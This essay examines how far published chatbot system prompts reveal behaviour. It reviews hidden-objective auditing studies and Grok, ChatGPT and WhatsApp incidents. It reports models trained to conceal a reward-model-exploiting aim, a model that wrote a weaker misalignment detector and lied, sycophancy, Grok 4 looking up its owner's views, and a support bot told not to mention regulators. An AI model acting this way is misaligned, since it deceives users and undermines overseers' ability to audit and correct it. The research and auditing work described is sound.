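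Tests in which the user's request conflicts with the system prompt probably underestimate how reliably models follow a hidden commercial instruction. Customers can't argue against the Alder kettle instruction if they don't know about it, and McCauley and colleagues found that models passed 96.6 percent of tests in which the user's request was compatible with the system prompt. A rule that protects people from a chatbot often has to hold when a user is trying to break it. Someone reading a published prompt therefore has more reason to expect the model to follow the Alder kettle instruction than to expect it to follow a ban on dangerous advice.

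A published prompt is also more informative when the model follows it reliably. If a model follows its system prompt 98 percent of the time, the prompt is a fairly good forecast of what the model will do on the subjects it covers. At 60 percent, the prompt is closer to a statement of what the company hopes the model will do. Better models should follow their prompts more reliably, which would make published prompts better forecasts.

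### Many rules and long conversations

Product prompts often contain dozens of rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules at once, most of which required or banned particular words. With 80 rules or more, the models almost never followed all of them. Changing the format of the list or moving it from the system prompt to the user's message made no difference.

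A test that counts a single slip as failure can make a model look less reliable than it is. Suppose a model follows each rule 95 percent of the time and its slips are independent. It will follow all of 10 rules with probability 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, and all of 80 rules with probability 0.95^80, or less than 2 percent. But readers can't tell from a published list of 80 rules which ones the model will break.

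A system prompt can also lose influence during a long conversation, as it makes up less and less of the input. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that the model's attention to the prompt fades as other text accumulates. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations. Adherence fell over time even when there was only a single rule, introduced in the first turn. When the testers added or replaced rules at random points, accuracy fell by 27 percent on average between the first turn and the last. However, this benchmark introduced its rules during the conversation, so it didn't directly test system prompts.

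*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates recalling a rule from complying with it, because a model may state a rule correctly and then break it in its reply. Asking a chatbot whether it still has an instruction is therefore a poor way to check whether it follows that instruction.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that the drift levelled off, and that simple reminders of the model's goal reduced it. A company can insert such reminders automatically partway through a conversation. They would then be part of the prompt stack, and a company that published only its opening prompt would leave out text that affects how well that prompt works.

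### Models trained to hide an aim

In the experiments described so far, readers could at least learn from the prompt what somebody wanted the model to do. But training can give a model an aim that appears in no prompt, and teach it to deny having that aim. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), to test whether auditors could discover the aim.

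The hidden aim involved reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit most of the mistakes, but left some out. The model exploited the omitted ones too, so it had learned more generally to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Further training taught it not to reveal this aim.

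Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. The successful teams searched the training documents, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. For example, when the model was adding chocolate to a recipe, an investigator might find activity related to the preferences of reward models.

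In a follow-up, the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, found that the model concealed its aim only when writing as the assistant. When they had it write the user's side of the conversation, it described its aim, because the training in concealment had covered only the assistant's replies. An outsider can sometimes do this without the weights, but only if the company's service lets them control the format of the input, which most chatbot apps don't.

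A larger follow-up study suggests that outsiders may have a better chance than the fourth team's failure implies. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly did not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent them messages, especially when other models supplied a wide variety of test questions. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Behaviours trained in with documents were easier to detect than those trained in with example conversations.

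The teams in the earlier study had to explain why their model behaved oddly, while the task in *AuditBench* was to identify the hidden behaviour itself. An official who wants to know whether a shopping assistant favours Alder needs only to identify the behaviour, and could learn a lot by asking the assistant enough varied questions. The official would probably need training records to find out whether the shop, its contractor or the model's maker was responsible. Reading an ordinary system prompt would not have exposed the hidden aim in either study, because the researchers had put it in the model's weights.

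Training can link a behaviour to anything that occurs in ordinary conversations, such as a recipe, a request for code or a question about hard water, so the behaviour can appear even if the system prompt doesn't mention it. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't tell a model to add chocolate, but a model trained to treat chocolate as part of a good answer has no reason to leave it out.

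A behaviour learned in training can also appear in some settings and not others. The Decoder's *Strict anti hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage* reports on an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat in training. After Anthropic tried to correct it, the model behaved well in ordinary chat but still misbehaved in programming. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misaligned models. Someone who read an innocent prompt and then tested the model in a few ordinary chats would have been wrongly reassured.

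The same research found that when the system prompt used in training strictly forbade cheating, the model became more likely to sabotage work and lie. Anthropic therefore tried prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable. Most readers would consider the strict wording safer. They also couldn't object to either version, because a company can delete a training prompt before release without removing what the model learned from it. Hidden tendencies can also be unintended. GPT-4o became sycophantic through training that OpenAI had meant to improve it.

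### Two prompts and two sets of weights

Suppose the kitchenware shop sells four kettles that handle hard water equally well, and is choosing between two models. One has no preference among brands. A contractor fine-tuned the other on old sales chats in which staff pushed the Alder. The shop can give either model a neutral prompt or the prompt with the kettle line. These invented figures show how often the assistant recommends the Alder first:

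| | Model with no preference | Model trained on the old sales chats |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 25 percent | 80 percent |
| Prompt with the kettle line | 90 percent | 95 percent |

A customer who reads the neutral prompt learns that the shop didn't use it to tell the assistant to recommend the Alder. The customer still can't tell whether the assistant recommends the Alder a quarter of the time, as an even-handed one would, or four times out of five. The shop may not know either, if it bought the model from the contractor and never tested it.

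A customer who reads the kettle line learns what the shop wanted and can reasonably expect biased advice, because models usually carry out instructions that the user doesn't oppose. But the customer can't tell from the line how much of the bias it causes. It adds 65 percentage points with one model and 15 with the other, and it might add hardly any with a model that tends to disregard its system prompt. If an official made the shop delete the line, customers would get fair advice from the model with no preference, but almost the same bad advice as before from the model trained on the sales chats.

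The published prompt is still useful to somebody who can test the assistant. A journalist might find that the assistant recommends the Alder 80 percent of the time, which could have many causes. To check whether the prompt is one of them, the journalist can give several other models the same neutral prompt, facts about the four kettles and questions. If those models recommend the Alder about a quarter of the time, the prompt is probably not the cause, and the journalist can ask the shop about the model's training, its tool descriptions and its search results.

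## What prompts explained in known incidents

After a public failure, outsiders know only what the chatbot did and have to infer the cause, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the prompt themselves. Most of the well-known cases involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In 2025 xAI blamed text in Grok's prompt for three embarrassing episodes, and after the second it promised to publish its system prompts.

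### Two edits that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, Grok briefly left out sources that accused Elon Musk, who runs xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

xAI didn't yet publish its prompts, but it didn't try to hide them either. In a post that later disappeared from X, and which Willison quotes in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, Babuschkin wrote: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." He thought users should be able to see what xAI was asking Grok to do. In practice they had to get the text from Grok, and a model can leave out lines or invent them.

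xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers to the same questions stayed softer than before, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In tests that April, Grok still didn't repeat its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as fine-tuning. That is plausible, but a routine model update or a change in the posts that Grok's search returned could have had the same effect. When somebody asked xAI to be open about these other controls as well, Babuschkin replied, "Good point."

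On May 14, 2025, users of X who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary, or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase comes from a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, first documented the behaviour, and CNBC reproduced it. Grok told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea, but in several other replies it said it had instructions to treat the genocide as real, so users couldn't rely on it to explain its own behaviour.

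xAI gave its explanation two days later. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody had modified the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in the words of the statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said the change broke its internal policies and had bypassed its review process. It didn't identify the person responsible or mention any punishment.

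xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated record of every change, so that the public could comment on each edit. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

There is good evidence that the prompt caused this episode. The replies suddenly began raising the same subject whatever the question was, and stopped doing so after xAI restored the old text. But publishing the prompt probably wouldn't have exposed the edit any sooner. An employee who can bypass a review can probably also avoid posting the new text on GitHub, and users noticed the replies within hours anyway. Publication is better at exposing edits that the company approves of but the public might not.

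The same prompt may have had a second effect. On May 15, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews and suggested somebody might have manipulated the number for political reasons. A version of the temporary prompt that users extracted from Grok included a general instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". According to The Decoder, Grok may have applied this instruction to the Holocaust, probably without anybody intending it. If so, the case resembles the experiment in which two sentences about a socialist user led Claude to insult centrists. In both, a reader of the prompt could easily have failed to predict the result. xAI didn't say whether the prompt and the Holocaust remarks were connected, and the only evidence of the instruction's wording comes from Grok.

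### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

By July, people outside xAI could look up the prompt, so the next failure was a test of how much that helped them.

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Within two days, the public prompt for the bot on X included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On July 8, the bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game villain, and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. The next day it deleted the line about political incorrectness from the public prompt.

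Anyone following the public record would naturally have suspected that line. On July 10, Willison wrote that his best guess at the cause was that line and another instructing Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

xAI's own account, published late on July 11, blamed different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that does its work before the model runs. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that xAI had stopped using. *groks instructies*, an anonymous web page that reproduces the statement at greater length, lists eleven of them. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. Others described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for being unafraid of controversy) and as extremely sceptical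 of mainstream authority and media.

xAI says it then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to find out which part is responsible for an effect. It settled on three instructions:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging, and not repeat what the post already said.

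Together, these lines could cause harm that none of them mentions. Matching the tone of a hateful post meant writing a hateful reply, and because the reply also had to be engaging without repeating the post, Grok had to add something new. xAI concluded that the lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending people and didn't find it. The prompt the public had been reading lacked the lines xAI now blamed, which a piece of software had added to the prompt stack separately. Careful readers of the published prompt therefore had a plausible explanation that was wrong, if xAI is right.

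Some later accounts confuse xAI's May and July explanations. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, by Neumann and colleagues, attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt and presents this as xAI's explanation. But xAI had used that language in May. In July it described an update with an unintended effect and didn't accuse anybody of acting without permission. The difference matters because a second reviewer might stop an unauthorized edit, but catching old instructions in a software update requires somebody to inspect the complete input that reaches the model. xAI said it normally tested the bot, its prompt and its tools together before release, so those tests either didn't cover this update or missed the problem.

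### Doubts about xAI's explanation

Some observers doubted that a few instructions could have this effect. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, published before xAI gave its account, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, said he thought a change in training was a likelier cause than the deleted public line. If one line of a prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Willison relayed a similar point from the programmer Ian Bicking, that a small edit to the system prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism.

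Musk's comments also seem to conflict with xAI's official statement, which called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The foundation model is the trained model on which the product runs. If he was right, deleting the eleven instructions removed what triggered the behavior but left the model's tendency toward it in the weights.

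xAI's explanation relies on Grok copying the tone of extremist posts, and Musk had said that the bot was "too compliant to user prompts". Yet Engadget reported that some of the antisemitic replies were unprovoked, and the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* notes. Unprovoked replies are harder to blame on the instruction to match a post's tone, though other lines in the prompt might account for them.

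The posts began within hours of the update, which supports xAI's account. xAI also says it simulated the posts and threads that had led to the bad replies and confirmed that deleting the instructions fixed the problem, but it didn't release the results, so outsiders can't check them. Most likely, the instructions triggered the behaviour and Grok's training made it easy to trigger. Giving the eleven instructions and the same threads to the July version of Grok and to several competing models would be a better test of Bicking's claim. If only Grok praised Hitler, the prompt would be a small part of the explanation.

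### What the edit history was good for

Although xAI's public record didn't contain the lines that it blamed for the July 8 posts, it did show how the company responded. Neumann and colleagues reproduce several edits to the prompt for the bot on X:

- On July 9, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims.
- On July 12, it added a line that again allowed Grok to be politically incorrect if its claims were well substantiated, and described Grok as unafraid to make fair criticisms.
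- On July 15, it deleted a line that gave Grok a dry sense of humour, permitted vulgarity and prohibited parroting "the crap from context". It added a line that required answers to come from Grok's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI.

On July 12, three days after deleting the line, xAI restored something very similar. It is unlikely to have done so if it thought the line had made Grok praise Hitler, so the edit fits xAI's claim that other text was responsible. The edit also shows that xAI still wanted Grok to be politically incorrect, which the apology didn't make clear. But neither edit proves anything about how the line affected Grok.

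The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed with different system prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Through xAI's API, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents.

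In June, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence more deadly than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 11, xAI's edits to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version of Grok that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

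The Times applied the kitchenware shop's test to a real product, provided that its reporters used the same model throughout. No edit to the prompt changed the answers on abortion very much, so the prompt's influence had limits. The test's main weakness is that the model reached through the API may not be the one that served X on the date in question. And if the Times used only the prompts on GitHub, its test left out the eleven instructions that xAI's software added on July 7.

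Outsiders learned the most from the published history about a slow political shift that xAI had approved, and the least about the worst day in Grok's history. For the political shift, they could identify the line, date it, measure its effect and compare it with the owner's complaints, which is something like what AI Futures had hoped for. However, the exposure doesn't seem to have discouraged xAI. On July 15, the company went back to a prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, and another revised prompt from that month, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, permitted them if they had empirical support.

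Politicians reacted to the posts more than to the prompts. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the bot insulted its president. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 14 US senators and two House members asked Musk to say in writing by August 11 which checks xAI had introduced after promising them in May, how it tested Grok before the May and July updates, and whether those tests had given any warning. No published prompt could have answered these questions. The letter comes close to making Congress a forum in Bovens's sense, but it mentions no penalty for failing to reply.

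### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9, while the bot on X was still in disgrace. Users soon noticed that the new model sometimes looked up what Musk thought before it answered a controversial question. Asked about the Middle East, it searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. In a case that TechCrunch reported, a summary of its reasoning read "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". It did nothing of the kind when asked for the best type of mango.

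According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the system prompt advised Grok to handle contentious topics by finding sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". It contained no instruction to search for Musk's views, so somebody who had read only the prompt would have expected balance.

xAI's explanation was that the model reasons that, as an AI, it has no opinions of its own. It knows that it is Grok 4 and that xAI made it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order to agree with the company. If that is right, the only part that the prompt need have played was to give the model its name and maker, which nearly every system prompt does. Training would account for the rest. But this is xAI's interpretation of its model's reasoning, and the company released no experiment to support it.

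Another fault involved retrieval. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found jokes about the events of July 8, treated them as facts about itself, and called itself MechaHitler. The prompt was harmless in this case, and perhaps the weights were too.

xAI dealt with both faults by editing prompts and posted the new text on GitHub. Besides the line about independent analysis, it added one that warned Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and preferences. It later extended that warning to cases in which a user asks Grok to search. The Decoder reported that xAI also meant to correct the searches for Musk's views in the model. Until it did, any version of Grok 4 running without the new line might have gone on consulting its owner, including versions inside other companies' products.

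People discovered this behaviour because Grok 4 displayed its searches as it worked. Willison told the Associated Press that anybody who asked it a pointed question could watch it look up Musk's posts on the subject. The published prompt helped less, by letting critics check whether xAI had ordered the behaviour. That check was less convincing because the prompt for the bot on X turned out, in the same week, to be missing eleven instructions. Later that week a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, wouldn't show its prompt, though this may have been a display fault.

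### ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's images

OpenAI had a comparable problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model, made it flatter users and praise bad ideas. The cause was a change in training. OpenAI had begun to reward the model partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The company still responded first by editing the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", as Neumann and colleagues quote it. It then restored the previous version of the model.

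Neumann and colleagues cite the case, along with Grok's July posts, as an example of how changing a prompt can alter a model's behaviour. Changing the prompt did help repair ChatGPT's behaviour, but the prompt hadn't caused the problem. OpenAI didn't publish ChatGPT's system prompt, and publishing it would not have warned readers of the flattery. They would have seen the text change after the complaints began, and might have wrongly blamed the old wording.

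The troubling instructions in the Grok image scandal were public beforehand. In early January 2026, X users were using Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or in revealing clothes. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted who could generate images and which alterations Grok would make. The safety instructions in xAI's public repository prohibited sexual material about minors, but they also advised the model to assume that users had good intentions and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage.

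A child-protection group could have objected to that wording before the scandal, but it is much less certain that changing it would have prevented the images. The instructions were written for a chat model, while editing a photograph also involves an image model and filters that block some requests. xAI's restrictions on users and on types of alteration suggest that the larger failure was in the product around the model.

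### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

In October 2026, a company called Redact found hidden instructions for an AI in WhatsApp's help pages. Redact sells software that deletes people's old posts and messages, so it has a commercial interest in how hard WhatsApp makes deletion. Its founder describes the discovery in Saltman (2026), *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*. After noticing some odd text on October 8, Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. Browsers received these blocks with the rest of the page but didn't display them. The page code labelled them "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", according to Rijo (2026), *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots.

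Most of the blocks were routine, and some protected users. One prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that somebody enter a false age. The block on the page about deleting an account attracted the most attention. WhatsApp lets people delete an account only from inside the app on their main phone, so somebody who has lost the phone or the number can't do it. For these users, the hidden text repeated how long WhatsApp waits before deleting an unused account, which can be as long as a year. Then it added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also prohibited the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account for them, or that they try another phone with a working number.

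A second block of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. From then on, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy. It was also not to refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR (the European Union's data-protection law), "including when a user raises them directly".

WhatsApp told WIRED that the text was for its support chatbot and had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. Its spokesman Joshua Breckman said the company wanted the chatbot to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". This is a reasonable defence of most of the second block, since no company wants a chatbot to assess a lawsuit against it. It works less well for the first, because trying another phone isn't a legal matter and, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht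 verschweigen*, telling people a regulator exists isn't legal advice. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells them this and names the Irish Data Protection Commission.

Nobody knows whether the chatbot followed the instructions. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) makes clear that Redact read them but didn't test the chatbot's answers. Models usually follow an instruction that the user doesn't oppose, so a person who asked how to delete an account from a lost phone may well have been told nothing about regulators. Asking outright which regulator to complain to would have conflicted with the instructions, and the chatbot's answer in that case is harder to predict.

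A published system prompt would probably not have shown these instructions. The label suggests that software was meant to include the blocks when it passed a help page to a model and leave them out for human readers. If so, when a customer asked about deleting an account, the software retrieved the relevant page and passed it to the chatbot with the ban on mentioning regulators included. The system prompt might have contained only a harmless line such as "Answer from the help pages". A disclosure rule limited to system prompts would therefore not have covered an instruction that was written in plain English, applied to every customer with the same problem, and was more questionable than most of what companies publish.

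Including such text in a disclosure rule would be fairly easy here. The help pages are already public and contain nothing about individual customers, so WhatsApp could have displayed the blocks. Doing the same for a chatbot that searches the whole internet would be impossible.

The instructions disappeared soon after they were discovered, but perhaps only from public view. Both blocks were still on the pages on the evening of October 15, and all 102 had gone by the early hours of October 18. Anyone can check this for the account deletion page by comparing Internet Archive copies from before and after. But WhatsApp said it had fixed the bug that made the instructions visible, not that it had withdrawn them, and it defended their purpose. The chatbot may still receive the same text by a route that outsiders can't see. If so, the public has lost the evidence without any benefit to customers.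 Somebody could find out by asking the chatbot, in several wordings, what a person with a lost phone can do.

### The incidents side by side

| Incident | Likely cause | Could the public read the cause at the time? | Who traced the cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok leaves out criticism of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | An edit to the prompt, perhaps with other changes | Only by getting the text from Grok | xAI | xAI removed the edit, but the answers stayed softer |
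| ChatGPT flatters users, April 2025 | Training | No | OpenAI | A new prompt, then the old model |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | An edit to the prompt | Only by getting the text from Grok | xAI, after press reports | A promise to publish prompts and tighten review |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Old instructions added by software, probably helped by training | No, although other parts of the prompt were public | xAI | An apology, new prompts, a letter from Congress |
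| Grok 4 looks up Musk's views, July 2025 | Training, according to xAI's account | No, but the public prompt contained no such order | xAI, after users saw the searches | New lines in the prompt |
| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | Unclear, probably weak limits on image editing | Some lenient instructions were public | Not settled | Investigations and restrictions |
| WhatsApp's support chatbot, October 2026 | Instructions in help pages, with unknown effect | Only in the code of the pages, by mistake | Redact found the text | WhatsApp removed the text from view |

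In the three cases that xAI blamed on prompts, the text it held responsible was never in a prompt it had published. Two of the three happened before xAI started publishing prompts, so only the posts of July 2025 tested publication, and one failure at one company is very weak evidence against it.

The table also leaves out every failure that nobody noticed, and that omission probably matters more than anything the table includes. Grok's bot answers in public, where millions of people can see it insert South Africa into a conversation about baseball, but most chatbots answer in private. If an assistant nudged customers towards the Alder, each of them would see one reasonable recommendation and have no cause to complain. The experts who worked with a biased agent on the farming cooperative would not have reported an incident either. The known incidents are therefore mostly crude, while the argument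 for publishing prompts is strongest for subtle instructions.

The record also depends on what companies choose to explain. A bad line in a prompt is a convenient cause to admit, because the company can blame one employee or old code, delete the line and announce a fix. A fault in the weights is harder to find, costs more to repair and casts doubt on the whole product. Companies may therefore attribute too many failures to prompts, and in most of these cases only they had the evidence.

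The known incidents also leave out any cases where publishing prompts prevented a problem. If an xAI employee decided against a slanted instruction because strangers would read it on GitHub, there was no incident for journalists to report. Counting incidents therefore can't show how often this happens, or what share of chatbot failures come from prompts. Estimating that share would require examining a random sample of products, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

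## Whether published prompts match what runs

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 on lines in its prompt that did not appear in the version the company had published, and nobody outside the company could have known about the difference. A published prompt is a company's claim about what its product uses, and most chatbots don't have a published prompt.

### Which companies publish

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked at seven AI companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' system prompts. It added the Chinese company Alibaba that winter and the French company Mistral in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. The result was the same each time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai all had "no transparency" on the prompts of their deployed models.

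Anthropic released one prompt in March 2024, with Claude 3, and has published prompts steadily since that August. By June 2026 its pages covered 13 models, some with several dated versions, and Anthropic was still adding entries in November. The published prompts apply to Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that they leave out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. So nobody can check the cut described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* against an official text.

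The pages also leave out the API, which affects more people than programmers. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanied them, Anthropic acknowledged that the models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and had room to improve on child safety. It largely addressed these problems by updating the Claude app's system prompt. A business that uses the same model through the API doesn't get that fix automatically, but it can copy the wording because the prompt is published.

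xAI's repository looks more complete on paper. It has prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on X and on Grok's own website, for the bot on X, and for a feature that explains posts. It even includes text that xAI inserts before the instructions of businesses using its API. But when the Future of Life Institute checked, xAI had last updated the repository in December 2025. It's possible that no prompt changed for about half a year, but xAI had edited them several times in a single week of July 2025. The institute still credits xAI with publishing prompts "regularly", which seems generous.

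Coding tools are an exception to the general secrecy. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes OpenAI's public instructions for its coding tool Codex, which prohibit it from talking about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Mistral has released the code of its coding tool, Vibe, with the prompts in separate, readable files. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports that xAI released all the code of its tool, Grok Build, in July 2026, within hours of an outcry over the tool uploading users' entire folders to xAI's storage.

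The instructions in these tools are hard to hide because the tools run partly on the customer's computer, and the users are programmers who like to look for them. People who ask a chatbot about politics, medicines or household goods mostly use products whose prompts are secret.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal the system prompt in the company's own app. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's weights can write their own prompt but learns nothing about the one DeepSeek uses. The Future of Life Institute made this point in summer 2025 about DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

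The table combines the institute's June 2026 findings with what Willison and Anthropic's own pages add:

| Company | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for Claude's apps, with dated changes | Other versions, most tool and memory instructions, Claude Code, Claude Cowork |
| xAI | Several Grok prompts, last updated in December 2025 as of June 2026; the code of Grok Build | Any later changes to the Grok prompts |
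| OpenAI | Instructions for Codex | ChatGPT, and text that OpenAI adds to API requests |
| Mistral | Code and prompts of Vibe | Its chat assistant |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No prompts for the models the institute examined | Their chat assistants |

### Text that moves in and out of view

In May 2025, Willison compared Claude 4's published prompt with a leaked copy. Both began with the same material, but the leaked copy also described Claude's tools, with 6,471 tokens of instructions for web search alone. This additional material included rules on when to search, how many searches to run, and how much of a web page Claude could quote. One line instructed Claude never to "apologize or admit to any copyright infringement" when a user accused it, because Claude isn't a lawyer. There may be a good reason for that line, but it concerns how a company's product talks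 about the company's own legal exposure, which is the kind of instruction outsiders hope publication will reveal.

The leaked search instructions also prohibited Claude from reproducing song lyrics. In September 2026, a long ban on lyrics appeared in the published prompt for Fable 5.1. Willison called it new and suspected that Anthropic had added it because two music publishers had just sued. The lawsuit may explain why Anthropic put the ban in the core prompt and extended it to poems, logos and cartoon characters. But if the leak was genuine, Claude had been under a similar ban for over a year, at least in chats with search, and anyone relying only on the published history would have dated the policy wrongly.

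A company can also remove text from its published prompt and keep using it. The prompt for Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and the published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this. According to Willison's automated summary of the changes, Anthropic had replaced the procedure. However, when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the answer included detailed rules for ending conversations and attributed them to one of several blocks of text that follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. The answer could be wrong, but it fits Anthropic's statement that the company uses other versions of the prompt.

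Anthropic seems to have added that statement recently. What appears to be an earlier copy of its introductory page doesn't mention unpublished versions, though it already mentions separate pages for each model, which Willison first noticed in September 2026. Readers of that copy had little reason to suspect that the published text applied only to some chats.

Extracted prompts can fill in part of what is missing. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares extracted copies of the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts. Where his copies overlap with the published text that Willison examined, they agree closely. Both include a new rule against words such as "honestly", and both show that Anthropic deleted rules against encouraging people to keep talking to Claude. The dated prompts show the deletion but not the reason for it. Breunig would like to see the data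 behind it, and suggests that the rules may have made conversations end abruptly or, less innocently, may have reduced use of the product.

Breunig's copies also include kinds of rules that Anthropic doesn't publish, such as a list of which financial details about a person count as sensitive. In the copy for Fable 5, the list includes income, debts and credit scores. The copy for Fable 5.1 adds exceptions that let Claude store a person's rent, bank and savings goals. A data-protection official would probably care more about this list than about the published text on bullet points.

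### Templates, reminders and silent changes

Even a complete published prompt may differ from the text the model receives. Anthropic's published prompt contains a placeholder for the current date. xAI's repository consists largely of templates written in a language called Jinja. For each conversation, software fills in a template's blanks and checks its conditions to decide which text to include.

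The kitchenware shop might publish a template that includes the condition "if the customer is logged in, insert the current promotions". This would be more informative than one finished prompt, because it shows that different customers can get different instructions. But a reader would also need to know what the shop inserts. The same template would be accurate in March, when the promotions might be empty, and in May, when they might contain the line about Alder kettles.

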